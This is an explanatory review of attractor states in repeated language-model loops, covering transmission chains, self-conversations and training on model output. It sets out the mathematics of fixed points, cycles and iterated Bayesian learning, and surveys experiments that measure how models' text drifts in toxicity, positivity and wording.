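# Attractor states in language models that rewrite each other's text, talk with copies of themselves, or train on model output

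## What is repeated, and what counts as an attractor

When people repeatedly feed a language model's output back to it as input, the text often drifts toward a recurring theme, style or stance. Researchers call this end state an attractor, a term from the mathematics of repeated processes. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that when two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 talked to each other with no set task, more than 90% of their conversations went from philosophy to mutual thanks and then to exchanges made up largely of symbols (recounted in Ko and Geiping, 2026, *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*).

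### Language models in brief

A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Claude, a token is about three and a half English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model gives every possible next token a probability, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. At a low setting of a parameter called temperature, the software nearly always picks the most likely token, so the same input gives nearly the same output each time. At a higher temperature, it picks less likely tokens more often. The context window is the amount of text the model can use as it generates more, which Anthropic compares to working memory. The model's only other source of information is what it learned in training.

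Training sets a neural network's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples to produce a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine the base model, partly with further examples and partly with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Post-training gives a model such as Claude its character as an assistant. The weights do not change in ordinary use.

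To compare texts by computer, researchers turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a small distance between two embeddings suggests that the texts are closely related. The distance alone does not show in what way they are alike. Ko and Geiping represent each turn of a conversation by 384 numbers, so they can draw the conversation as a path through space.

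### Three loops

Researchers have studied three ways of feeding model output back into a model, and the three ways differ in what changes from one step to the next.

In a transmission chain, each model receives only the text that the previous one produced. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a model a human-written text and an instruction, such as to rephrase it, then passed the result to a fresh instance with the same instruction, continuing for 50 steps. Only the text changes from step to step, because every instance has the same weights and instruction.

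In a self-conversation, two instances of the same model talk to each other, and both read the full transcript as it grows. A conversation between two different models is a mixed conversation. Because the transcript keeps growing, it can never return to an earlier state, but some feature of the latest turns, such as their subject or tone, can settle. The opening message also remains readable until the conversation outgrows the context window, whereas a chain discards its starting text after one step.

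The remaining loop is training on model output. Developers train a model on text that an earlier model wrote, then train the next model on the new model's text. In this loop the weights change, so the rule that turns one text into another changes too. Researchers track the whole range of text that a model produces, and they often find a loss of variety, which is called model collapse.

Any of these is a closed loop if the models receive only model-written text, with nothing new from people, tools or the world.

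A finding from one loop is weak evidence about the others, so each loop needs its own experiment. Suppose a model has a slight bias toward short sentences. In a chain, each rewrite can shorten the sentences a little more. In a conversation, long sentences from the opening turns stay in the context, and the model may imitate them, which would limit the bias. In training, the bias itself may grow, because the next model learns from sentences that are already shorter than those people write.

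### The vocabulary of attractors

An attractor is a state, or a small set of states, that a repeated process approaches from many different starting points. Mathematicians have not agreed on a more exact definition. Milnor (1985) compared several published definitions in *On the Concept of Attractor* and built on an informal one, "the set of points to which most points evolve".

The simplest kind of attractor is a fixed point, which the process leaves unchanged. One example comes from repeatedly halving a number and adding 1. Starting from 10, this gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on, approaching 2. Starting from −6, it gives −2, 0, 1, 1.5 and so on, also approaching 2. The process leaves 2 unchanged because half of 2 plus 1 is 2.

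Each step in this example closes half of the remaining distance, so the attractor strength over one step is 0.5. Over ten steps the strength is above 0.999, because less than a thousandth of the distance is left. A figure for strength means little, then, without the number of steps. Perez and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to properties of text such as positivity, the degree to which the wording is cheerful. They fitted a straight line that predicts the value after 50 steps from the value at the start:

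final value = *I* + *s* × initial value

Applying this line repeatedly leads to the point *I* / (1 − *s*), provided that *s* lies between −1 and 1. (In the number example, *I* is 1 and *s* is ½, so the point is 2.) The attractor's strength is defined as 1 − *s*. A straight line yields only one attractor, which is a weakness of the method. The positivity scores for two of the models, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, gathered around two separate values, and a single line can place the attractor between them, where few texts end up.

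A limit cycle is an attractor in which the process rotates among a few states. For example, if each step averages a number's absolute value with 1 and gives the result the opposite sign from the original number, 3 becomes −2, then 1.5, −1.25 and 1.125, and the sequence approaches an alternation between 1 and −1. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, observed something similar in prose. They had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase a sentence about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, and then repeatedly paraphrase its own output. The filibuster was a "safeguard" in round seven, a "protection" in round eight, and a "safeguard" again in round nine, in almost the same sentence as round seven.

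A process can have more than one attractor. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. The Stony Brook lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001) give the example of a rule that replaces *x* with *x*²(3 − 2*x*). Starting from 0.4, the sequence runs 0.352, 0.284, 0.197 and down to 0, while starting from 0.6 it runs 0.648, 0.716, 0.803 and up to 1. The value ½ divides the two basins. The rule leaves it unchanged, but it is not an attractor because even a slight change in either direction leads to 0 or 1. Ko and Geiping use "basin" more loosely, for the region in which a model's conversations end.

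At most temperature settings, a language model can produce different outputs from the same input. A random process may keep changing state while the share of time it spends in each state settles to a fixed value. These shares are its stationary distribution. Suppose that a sunny day is followed by another sunny day nine times in ten, and a rainy day by a sunny day five times in ten. The weather keeps changing, but in the long run five days in six are sunny, whatever the weather was at the start. A single run of a language model can therefore be misleading. Perez and colleagues ran 100 chains for each combination of model and instruction (20 starting texts, five times each) and compared the full distribution of results at every step.

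### Three tests of an attractor claim

*Attraction and Repulsion* sets three conditions for an attracting set and shows by counterexample that none of them follows from the other two. For text, the conditions are that different starting points converge, that the process undoes small disturbances, and that the end state lasts.

A perfect copying machine fails only the convergence criterion. It leaves every text unchanged and keeps small changes small, but it never brings two texts closer together. Ko and Geiping tested convergence by having copies of a model debate 20 controversial topics. They subtracted each topic's average from its embeddings so that the subject of the debate would not dominate the comparison, and found that a model's final turns lay closer to one another than to the final turns of any other model. The pattern held when they dropped the roles of supporter and opponent,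 and when they repeated some of the runs. All of these conversations began with public controversies, so the result would be stronger if it also covered very different starting points, such as a joke or a piece of computer code.

Convergence does not guarantee stability, so disturbances need a separate test. The lecture notes describe a point that moves slowly round a circle in one direction and always comes to rest at the same spot. If it is pushed slightly past that spot, it travels the whole way round before it returns. A conversation might behave the same way if one odd word set off pages of new argument before the two sides went back to their farewells. Wang and colleagues chose at random among four paraphrasing instructions and, in another experiment, alternated among four models. The two-step cycle persisted. These changes alter the rule, and the lecture notes prove that a small enough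 change of rule cannot eliminate a bounded attracting set, although it can shrink it. A more direct test is to edit the text midway and see whether the edit disappears.

An experiment can stop too soon to show where a process settles. Any number halved often enough enters the range from −1 to 1 and stays there, but it keeps moving toward 0. Someone who looked only at the range could mistake it for the end state. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) gives an example from the training loop, in which five runs grew more alike over ten generations and the changes became smaller in the later ones. The curve fitted to those changes puts 95% of the convergence at generation 17, which implies that about a sixth of the movement remained when the experiment ended. Perez and colleagues could check their attractors against later steps. They estimated them from the first 10 steps of each chain,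 and the estimates agreed with the texts at step 50.

### What an attractor is not

Plain repetition can look like an attractor. In a long conversation, a model's input includes its own earlier sentences, so it may copy them, and two conversations may end up repeating unrelated sentences. The paraphrasing cycle is stronger evidence of an attractor, because the model was given only the latest version each time and could not have copied the one before it.

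A common starting bias is also easy to mistake for convergence. If a model makes every text more polite on the first pass and changes nothing afterwards, the outputs will resemble one another, but not because of repetition. The strength measure does not detect this, because a model that ignored its input would score a perfect 1. Perez and colleagues therefore compared the texts after one step with the texts after many, and in most cases the difference grew as the chain went on. Ko and Geiping's conversations started in a shared region of the embedding space and separated by model only later, so the common starting point cannot explain where they ended.

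A process can also drift without approaching an attractor. Someone who steps left or right on each coin toss tends to wander further from the start over time, and separate walkers end up in different places. A text that gains a sentence with every rewrite changes in a consistent direction but never settles. In both cases, the steps don't get smaller and separate runs don't converge.

### From retold stories to cultural attraction

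Researchers studied such chains long before language models existed. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people reproduce a story or a drawing from memory, gave each version to the next person, and tracked the changes. In *Experiments on Remembering*, a chapter of the 1932 book *Remembering*, Bartlett wrote that material passing from person to person eventually reaches a "thoroughly conventionalised form", and that this form varies from group to group. On this account, one can learn something about the people doing the retelling from the end state.

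The anthropologist Dan Sperber turned the observation into a general theory in 1996. A folktale can change every time someone tells it and still remain the same tale for centuries, provided that the changes tend toward a particular version. *Cultural Attractors* (Claidière and Sperber, 2024) contrasts this with cultural selection, in which people copy faithfully but copy some variants more often than others. A tale becomes more memorable through selection when listeners pick the most memorable version they have heard, and through attraction when each teller rebuilds it in a more memorable form. In the chains of Perez and colleagues, only one version is passed on at each step, so there are no variants to select among, and the drift they found is attraction in Sperber's sense. Physical causes can also produce attraction. Dry stone walls, for example, look similar around the world partly because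 of gravity and the shapes of stones.

Sperber also warned that an attractor "does not physically 'attract' anything", in a passage quoted in Buskell's *What are cultural attractors?* (2017). Calling something an attractor describes a pattern but doesn't explain what causes it. Buskell found four meanings of the term in the literature: a patterned way in which individuals alter what they receive, a point around which variants cluster, a variant whose share is growing, and an equilibrium at which the population settles. A variant can fit one of these meanings and not another. For example, its share may grow for years even though a different variant finally prevails. Research on language models also uses the term in different senses. Perez and colleagues mean an equilibrium, which they calculate, while Ko and Geiping mean a region where the last turns of conversations cluster.

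### Theme, style, stance and value

It also matters whether the texts have converged in theme, style, stance or values. The theme of a text is its subject, such as consciousness or gratitude. Style is the manner of writing, including sentence length, warmth and the habit of commenting on the conversation. A stance is a position on a question, such as that a city should ban cars from its centre. A value is a priority that guides choices, such as putting honesty above kindness when the two conflict.

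Style and stance can change separately. Two debaters may come to write alike while still disagreeing, so Ko and Geiping measured stance apart from stylistic traits. Perez and colleagues tracked length, reading difficulty and positivity, which concern the manner of a text, and toxicity, which measures rude or disrespectful language. None of these four properties measures what a model would choose. An embedding mixes theme, style and stance, so a shift in it may come from any of them.

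Evidence about values has to come from choices, preferably many choices that are worded differently and each have something at stake. Two copies of Claude that end a conversation by thanking each other have converged on a theme and a tone. Researchers would have to test separately whether either copy would afterwards treat a user more generously, or accept a worse result to stay honest.

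## What theory says repeated transmission converges to

Bartlett's work on retold stories suggested that the end state of a chain depends on who does the retelling. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) proved a precise version of this idea in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*. If learners draw conclusions in a particular way, the result of a long chain depends only on what they expected before they saw any data, not on where the chain started. Psychologists have used the theorem to measure people's expectations, and more recently researchers have tried the same with language models. The theorem doesn't hold for learners that draw conclusions differently, as some language models do.

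### How each learner learns

In the model, which psychologists call iterated learning, a learner sees some data, settles on a hypothesis about what produced them, and produces new data for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish were thinking of language, where a child hears sentences, works out a language from them, and grows up to speak the sentences that the next child hears.

Each learner begins with a prior, which gives every hypothesis *h* a probability P(*h*) before any data arrive. P(*d* | *h*) is the probability of seeing the data *d* if *h* is true. After seeing *d*, the learner uses Bayes' rule to work out a new probability for *h*, called the posterior:

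P(*h* | *d*) = P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*d*)

Here P(*d*) is the probability of seeing *d*, averaged over all hypotheses with their priors as weights. The learner then samples a hypothesis from the posterior. For example, a learner who is 90% confident in a hypothesis adopts it nine times in ten.

Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of a prior as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a hypothesis. A prior in this sense need not be a conviction. Many things can affect the amount of evidence needed, including limited memory, experience with other subjects and the general tendencies of a learning algorithm.

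### Why the chain ends at the prior

Each learner's hypothesis depends, through the data, on the previous learner's hypothesis and on nothing earlier. The sequence of hypotheses is therefore a Markov chain, like the sunny and rainy days in the previous section. Under two conditions described below, a Markov chain with a finite number of states approaches a single stationary distribution from every starting point. So to find what iterated learning converges to, we only need to find a distribution that one round of learning leaves unchanged.

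The prior is such a distribution. Suppose that the current learner holds each hypothesis with exactly its prior probability. The data that this learner produces then have the overall probability P(*d*). The next learner adopts *h* with probability P(*h* | *d*), so the total probability of adopting *h*, added up over all possible data, is

Σ P(*h* | *d*) × P(*d*) = Σ P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*) = P(*h*)

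The first equality follows from Bayes' rule, with P(*d*) cancelling out. The second holds because the probabilities of all possible data under *h* add up to 1. The next learner and every learner after that therefore also hold *h* with its prior probability.

This happens because only the first learner sees the starting data directly, while the prior influences every learner in the chain.

To see how quickly this happens, suppose there are two hypotheses, A with a prior of 0.7 and B with a prior of 0.3. Each learner passes on one signal, which points to that learner's own hypothesis 80% of the time. After a signal for A, the weights are 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 for A and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for B, so the posterior for A is 0.56/0.62, or 0.903. After a signal for B, the weights are 0.14 and 0.24, so the posterior for A is 0.368.

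If the previous learner held A, the next one adopts A with probability 0.8 × 0.903 + 0.2 × 0.368 = 0.796. If the previous learner held B, the probability is 0.2 × 0.903 + 0.8 × 0.368 = 0.475. Now imagine many such chains running side by side, and let *p* be the share in which the current learner holds A. After one more step the share is

0.796*p* + 0.475(1 − *p*) = 0.475 + 0.321*p*

Under this rule, the share of chains holding A stays constant only at 0.7, the prior for A. If every chain starts at B, the share rises to 0.475, 0.628, 0.677 and then 0.693 over successive transmissions. If every chain starts at A, it falls to 0.796, 0.731 and then 0.710.

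The accuracy of the signal affects how fast the process converges but not where it ends up. With an 80% signal, each step leaves 32% of the remaining distance to 0.7. With a 99% signal, each step leaves 95%, so about 62% of the original distance remains after ten steps. An experiment that stopped there would mostly reflect the starting point.

### When a chain gets stuck

With a perfect signal, every learner copies the one before, and the chain never leaves its starting hypothesis. This breaks the first of the two conditions, that the chain must be able to get from any state to any other. The second is that it must not be locked into a regular cycle.

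Language models can break both conditions. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, treat repeated rewriting as a Markov chain whose states are whole sentences, and they point out that nothing guarantees either condition. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-7B, set to always pick the most likely token, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Which version appears in round 100 depends on which one the chain started with.

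Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, met a milder form of the problem with BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in hidden words. They repeatedly hid one word of a sentence and let BERT replace it, hoping to end with sentences that represented what BERT had learned about English. Some chains produced exactly the same sentence for thousands of rounds. Once a phrase such as "Papua New Guinea" had formed, BERT was unlikely to change any one of its words while the other two remained. They therefore gave each round a one-in-a-thousand chance of hiding the whole sentence and starting again. They also chose which word to hide at random, because BERT's guesses for different positions may be inconsistent with one another, and different fixed orders can then lead to different end states.

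With these precautions, the method worked fairly well. The frequency ranking of words in the resulting sentences correlated at 0.75 with the ranking in BERT's training text. This is encouraging for the general idea because the right answer was known in advance. It also shows that a text that stays the same for thousands of rounds may only be a place where the chain moves slowly.

### Learners who pick the likelier hypothesis

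Instead of sampling, a learner who is 63% sure of B could adopt B, which would give the best chance of matching the previous learner. This small change alters the end state of the chain.

With the same prior and the same 80% signal, the learner picks A after a signal for A. After a signal for B, the posterior for A is 0.368, so the learner picks B. The learner therefore always follows the signal, and the prior never affects the decision. Chains move from A to B one time in five and from B to A just as often, so in the long run half of them are at A. The same would happen with any prior for A between 0.5 and 0.8.

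If the signal is right only 60% of the time, the weights after a signal for B are 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 for A and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for B. The learner picks A anyway, and so does every later learner, so A's long-run share is 1.0. Someone who assumed the end state matched the prior would estimate the prior at 50% in the earlier case and 100% in this one, although it was 70% in both.

When each learner picks the likelier hypothesis, repeated transmission can also turn a weak preference into a strong one. Suppose that half of all signals carry no information, because both hypotheses predict them equally well, and the rest point to the correct hypothesis 80% of the time. A learner with a prior of 0.51 for A picks A after every uninformative signal. The formulas of Griffiths and Kalish then imply that 85.7% of learners pick A in the long run.

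Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths found a much larger effect in a toy model of grammar in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*. Each language assigned one of four classes to each of four meanings, which makes 256 possible languages. Four of these were completely regular, with every meaning in the same class. The learners had a weak preference for regularity, and their prior gave these four languages a combined probability of about 2%. When each learner picked the most probable language after hearing three examples, the combined probability of the four regular languages eventually rose to about 84%. With ten examples per learner, it rose to 58%. Often the strength of the preference made no difference, and only the prior's ranking of the languages mattered.

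If chains of language models work this way, a strong attractor is poor evidence that any single model has a strong tendency. Each model may lean only slightly toward the attractor, with repetition producing most of the effect.

The proof assumes that all learners share one prior. When a chain mixes learners with different biases, the stronger biases tend to dominate, though not in a straightforward way, according to work by Navarro and colleagues summarised in *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away*. The proof also assumes that all the data come from the previous learner. If learners can check their conclusions against the world, the end state depends on the world as well.

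### Reading off GPT-4's expectations

If a chain ends at the prior, one can measure a prior by running chains and looking at where they end. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, did this with OpenAI's model GPT-4. In one task, they told GPT-4 the current age of a randomly chosen man and asked what age he would reach. If the answer was 80, their software drew a random age between 1 and 80 for the next man and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each task, at a temperature of 1, the setting at which the software picks tokens with the probabilities that the model assigns. GPT-4's weights stayed fixed throughout. (*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* applies the same idea to repeated retraining, and interprets the shared end state of its runs as the model's prior.)

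Six of the tasks concerned everyday quantities: men's lifespans, film takings, film running times, poem lengths, pharaohs' reigns and cake baking times. The chains took between 2 rounds (lifespans) and 11 (film takings) to settle. Judging by the graphs, GPT-4's most common final answers in all six tasks matched those of people in earlier experiments of the same kind. Pharaohs were a partial exception, since people tend to overestimate the length of pharaohs' reigns and GPT-4 was more realistic.

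In another task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin tosses and estimated how many of another hundred would be heads. The software then tossed a simulated coin with that bias ten times for the next round. The estimates shifted over the rounds until most were close to 0 or 100. Experiments with people had given a similar result.

Zhu and Griffiths also tried three questions about the future. The median answers were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars.

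They could directly test one of the recovered priors, which described how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off. They asked GPT-4 new questions about this and compared its answers with the predictions of Bayes' rule under different priors. For proteins that switch a gene on, the predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the answers under the recovered prior and 0.85 under a flat prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that switch a gene off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the flat prior had a slightly smaller error. Overall, the recovered prior did only a little better, which is not strong support for it. The difference may be small because the questions supplied enough data to outweigh most priors.

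The method also requires GPT-4 to interpret the data according to the process the software uses to generate them. This is plausible for coin tosses but much less so for superhuman AI. In that case, each prompt gave a year in which AI reached human level and asked when superhuman AI would follow. The software drew the year for human-level AI at random between 2024 and GPT-4's previous answer. There is little reason to think that GPT-4 reasons as if that year were drawn this way, so the median of 2042 may reflect the procedure as much as GPT-4's expectations.

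### Models that do not sample

The most serious objection is to the assumption that a model samples from its posterior, which a temperature of 1 does not ensure. If a model puts nearly all of its probability on one number, the software will pick that number nearly every time. In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Cui and Yu (2025) found that some models are nearly deterministic in this way and showed how this affects the coin experiment.

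A guesser with no prior who sees 7 heads in 10 tosses predicts 70 in 100. The software then tosses a coin with a 70% chance of heads ten times, and the guesser bases its next prediction on the result, which averages 7 heads but may be 6 or 8. As this repeats, the number of heads drifts at random, with no bias in either direction, until it reaches 0 or 10. It then stays there, because a prediction of 0 or 100 in 100 makes every later toss come up the same. Starting from 7 heads, the chain ends at all heads 70% of the time and at all tails 30% of the time. The final estimates cluster at the two extremes, as GPT-4's did, even though the guesser never expected coins to be biased. Cui and Yu call such a result a "false prior".

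Their test varies the starting point. A chain of sampling learners should reach the same distribution from every start, whereas the naive guesser's end state depends on the initial number of heads. They tried six models on the coin task. GPT-4o-mini's end state depended on the start, and its results fitted the formula for the naive guesser. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B gave the same distribution from every start. None of the three had estimates that gathered at both extremes. The two Claude models' estimates centred on a fair coin, and Llama's leaned toward tails. GPT-4o nearly always ended at all heads. It avoided ever predicting zero heads, so all heads was the only place a chain could get stuck. The small model Gemma-2-2B showed the opposite pattern.

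Cui and Yu did not test GPT-4, so they did not show that its result was a false prior. Zhu and Griffiths started their coin chains from three biases (30%, 50% and 70% heads), and splitting the results by starting point would help determine whether it was.

However, a model can pass the test without sampling. In the example with two hypotheses and an 80% signal, learners who always pick the likelier hypothesis reach a share of 0.5 from every start, although their prior is 0.7. In practice, GPT-4o ended at all heads from every start, for a reason that has little to do with its beliefs about coins. Cui and Yu acknowledge that a deterministic process could in principle pass, but they take passing as a sign that the model has some prior. Even if they are right, the end state would not reveal that prior.

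The lifespan results are more convincing. All six models reached similar distributions from every starting point, and none replied with the man's current age, as a naive guesser would. The naive guesser gives that answer because the chance of meeting a man at exactly that age is highest if he lives no longer than that. But the final answers of a model that always gave its single best estimate would also not depend on the starting age, because the software draws a new random age in every round. Those answers would cover a narrower range than the lifespans the model actually expects.

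### Fitting a line instead of assuming a prior

Perez and colleagues avoid this problem by not assuming that a language model has a prior. They rely instead on the line described earlier, which predicts a property of the text such as positivity:

end = *I* + *s* × start

The attractor's position is the value that this rule leaves unchanged, so *x* = *I* + *s* × *x*, which gives *x* = *I*/(1 − *s*). Subtracting this value from both sides of the rule shows that each application multiplies the distance to the attractor by *s*. Each application therefore closes a fraction 1 − *s* of the distance, and this fraction is the attractor's strength.

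If *I* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.2, for example, the attractor is at 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and its strength is 0.8. A starting value of 0.9 becomes 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58, and then 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.516. The distance from the attractor shrinks from 0.4 to 0.08 and then to 0.016.

The line spans a whole chain of 50 steps, so it predicts 0.58 at step 50. It also predicts 0.516 at step 100 if a second chain starting from the final text follows the same line.

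The example with two hypotheses turns out to have the same form. The share of chains at A followed the rule 0.475 + 0.321*p*, and 0.475/(1 − 0.321) is 0.7. For learners who follow an 80% signal, the rule is 0.2 + 0.6*p*, which gives 0.5. The formula finds the correct end state in both cases, though only in the first is that state the prior. It can therefore show where a process is heading without any assumption about how the model chooses, at the cost of not explaining why. (In these examples the line is exact and describes a share of many chains. For real texts it is an approximation.)

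The formula also shows why a single rewrite can be uninformative. Suppose each step closes 2% of the remaining distance to an attractor at a positivity of 0.5. A text that starts at 0.9 moves only 0.008 in the first step, which would be hard to distinguish from random variation between rewrites. After 50 steps, 0.98⁵⁰ or 36% of the distance remains, so the strength over 50 steps is 0.64. After 200 steps, less than 2% remains.

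### What a straight line misses

When there are two attractors, as the positivity scores of the two Llama models suggested, the formula can give badly wrong results. Suppose that positivity runs from −1 to 1, that the starts are spread evenly, and that every text with a negative start ends at exactly −0.5 and every text with a positive start at 0.5. The best-fitting line then has *I* = 0 and *s* = 0.75, so the formula gives a weak attractor at 0, with a strength of 0.25, even though every text has settled completely at −0.5 or 0.5. If the true end points are −0.8 and 0.8, *s* is 1.2 and the formula indicates no attractor.

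Cycles cause a different error. If all the chains alternate together between 0.2 and 0.8, a line fitted at step 50 might show a perfect attractor at 0.2, and a line fitted at step 51 would then show one at 0.8. If some chains are at 0.2 while others are at 0.8, and their starting values don't affect which are where, the line is flat and the attractor appears at the chains' average, a value no text ever has.

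The method also compares only the two ends of the chain, so it cannot detect a sudden change in between. In one chain where Perez and colleagues had Mistral-7B continue a text, the number of hashtags rose from 12 to 283 in a single step. In several such chains, the length of the text jumped and later returned to its earlier value. Perez and colleagues removed the hashtags before fitting their lines and examined these chains separately. They also plotted the full range of values at every step, which is the simplest way to spot two clusters, an alternation or a jump before relying on the formula.

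## Experiments in which models rewrite each other's text

When models rewrite text in a chain, the text usually drifts further under looser instructions. With a strict instruction and a very low temperature, it may stop changing after a few steps. Most of the experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, which are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

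### Rephrasing, taking inspiration and continuing

Perez and colleagues used six models in their telephone-game study: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. They instructed each model to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it. The 20 starting texts were ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments. They ran five chains of 50 steps for each combination of model, instruction and starting text, for a total of 1,800 chains.

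One of the comments was an angry message to a supposed friend who had accused the writer of lying and sneered at his service in Vietnam. After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, the message was calmer but still ended the friendship. After 50 rounds of taking inspiration, it had become an essay in praise of "authentic connections", and after 50 rounds of continuing, a loving farewell to a friend who had died.

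The instruction to continue has such a large effect partly because each model passes on only its own continuation, so the original message is lost after one step.

Software scored every text on toxicity (from 0 to 1), positivity (from −1 to 1), length in characters, and difficulty. The difficulty score used sentence length and the share of long words to estimate how many years of schooling a reader would need. The researchers then calculated each attractor's strength over 50 steps.

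Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. The two tasks probably differed by 0.22 to 0.42 on the scale from 0 to 1. These tasks differ in more than the freedom they allow, so Perez and colleagues also asked Llama3-8B to write a text inspired by the previous one while making "very minor", "a few small", "moderate", "notable" or "radical" changes. Attraction again grew with freedom, except for attraction in text length. A request for radical changes is mostly about content, so it may not give a model more freedom to change the length.

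A higher temperature also strengthened attraction when Llama3-8B rephrased texts or took inspiration from them, but not when it continued them. This fits the same explanation, since continuing a text already gives the model a lot of freedom in what it writes.

### Differences between properties and models

Toxicity had the strongest attractors. It fell quickly to nearly zero with every model, whereas positivity kept much of its original spread when models rephrased. The toxicity result depends heavily on a few texts, because the five social media comments were the only starting texts the researchers chose to cover a range of toxicity. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with 100 starting texts, Llama3-8B gave similar results for nearly all the measures.

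GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B made them longer. The attractor for positivity was lower for Llama3-8B than for four of the other models, but this comparison is doubtful because Llama3-8B's scores formed two clusters. The statistical comparison of attractor positions found no reliable differences between models in length or difficulty. However, it had little chance of detecting any, because the ranges it gave for these differences are about as wide as its starting assumptions alone would produce.

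Perez and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Mixtral-8x7B and Llama3-70B. The post-trained versions had attractors at shorter and more difficult texts, and their attraction was stronger for toxicity and weaker for difficulty. The attractors for toxicity and positivity hardly moved, so the low toxicity was not simply due to post-training. Perez and colleagues suggest that developers had already removed much of the toxic text from the pretraining data. Another reason may be that most ordinary writing isn't rude. With only two pairs of models, the comparison can't separate these explanations.

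Testing only a model's first output can rank models in the wrong order for a system that rewrites text many times. In chains that began with one particular text and the instruction to take inspiration from it, Mistral-7B's first version was less toxic than Llama3-8B's, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic.

The estimates from the first ten steps gave a better forecast. The researchers compared them with step 50 only by looking at graphs and did not report the size of the error, so it is unclear how precise such a forecast would be.

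In chains that alternated between Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, the attractor often lay between the two models' own attractors, but not always, so averaging those two doesn't reliably predict the attractor of a mixed chain.

### Paraphrases that alternate

The four properties can settle while the wording keeps changing. Wang and colleagues studied the wording by having a model paraphrase 1,000 English sentences from a wide range of sources and 400 Chinese sentences, each for 15 rounds. In every round, the researchers generated ten candidates and passed the most probable one to the next round.

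The difference between two versions is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The periodicity score is 1 minus the average difference between each version and the one two rounds earlier. In English, the scores were 0.60 for Llama3-70B, 0.71 for Mistral-7B, 0.72 for Llama3-8B, 0.81 for GPT-4o, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B.

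A text that stopped changing would also score 1, so a high score doesn't prove a cycle. Wang and colleagues therefore compared every pair of rounds. Even-numbered versions resembled one another, and so did odd-numbered ones, but neighbouring versions differed more.

The models' choices also became more predictable. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict, and its lowest value, 1, means that the model is certain of every token. Over the rounds, the perplexity of each new version given the previous one fell, as did the perplexity of the previous version given the new one. The reverse perplexity was much higher at first, but the two soon reached the same level.

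### Why reversible tasks favour cycles

If sentence A is a paraphrase of sentence B, then B is also a paraphrase of A. A model can therefore always return to its previous wording, and will tend to if it favours that wording.

Suppose a sentence has four possible wordings, A, B, C and D, and the model gives them weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. The instruction to paraphrase rules out repeating the input. A model that always picks the most likely remaining wording rewrites A as B, and rewrites B, C or D as A. Every chain therefore ends up alternating between A and B, even though the model never sees its earlier outputs.

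The cycle also persists with some randomness. If the model samples according to the weights, it goes from A to B 75% of the time and from B to A 86% of the time. A chain at A is back at A two rounds later about 80% of the time, including the routes through C and D.

This explanation predicts a longer cycle if the model must avoid two earlier versions instead of one. After A and B, it would have to write C, and then return to A. Wang and colleagues tested this by showing the model the current and previous versions and asking for something different from both. The model then cycled through three versions.

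Periodicity scores were also high in other tasks the researchers considered reversible: 0.87 for translating back and forth, 0.86 for polishing, 0.83 for clarifying and 0.65 for switching between informal and formal style. The claim of reversibility is convincing for translation but less so for polishing, because polishing a text that is already well polished is unlikely to bring back a rougher version. A task that discards material, such as cutting a text to half its length, should not produce this kind of cycle.

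### Attempts to break the cycle

The cycle persisted when Wang and colleagues alternated prompts or models. The alternating models seemed to move toward wordings that all of them were likely to produce. The other models' paraphrases became easier for Llama3-8B to predict over successive rounds.

A prompt that demanded more varied grammar lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.80 to 0.67. With this prompt, versions two rounds apart differed by 0.33 on average, about half as much as a text and its direct paraphrase (0.68). Raising the temperature made the versions differ more, but the cycle remained until the output became nonsense.

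The researchers also changed 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms reduced the score only from 0.77 to 0.73. Random insertions and deletions reduced it to 0.66, and swapping words to 0.62. The small drop with synonyms is good evidence that the process undoes small changes in vocabulary.

Choosing a less probable candidate in each round weakened the cycle further but also preserved the meaning less well. Picking one of the ten at random was a reasonable compromise. Passing on the most probable candidate therefore helped produce the strong cycles in the main experiment.

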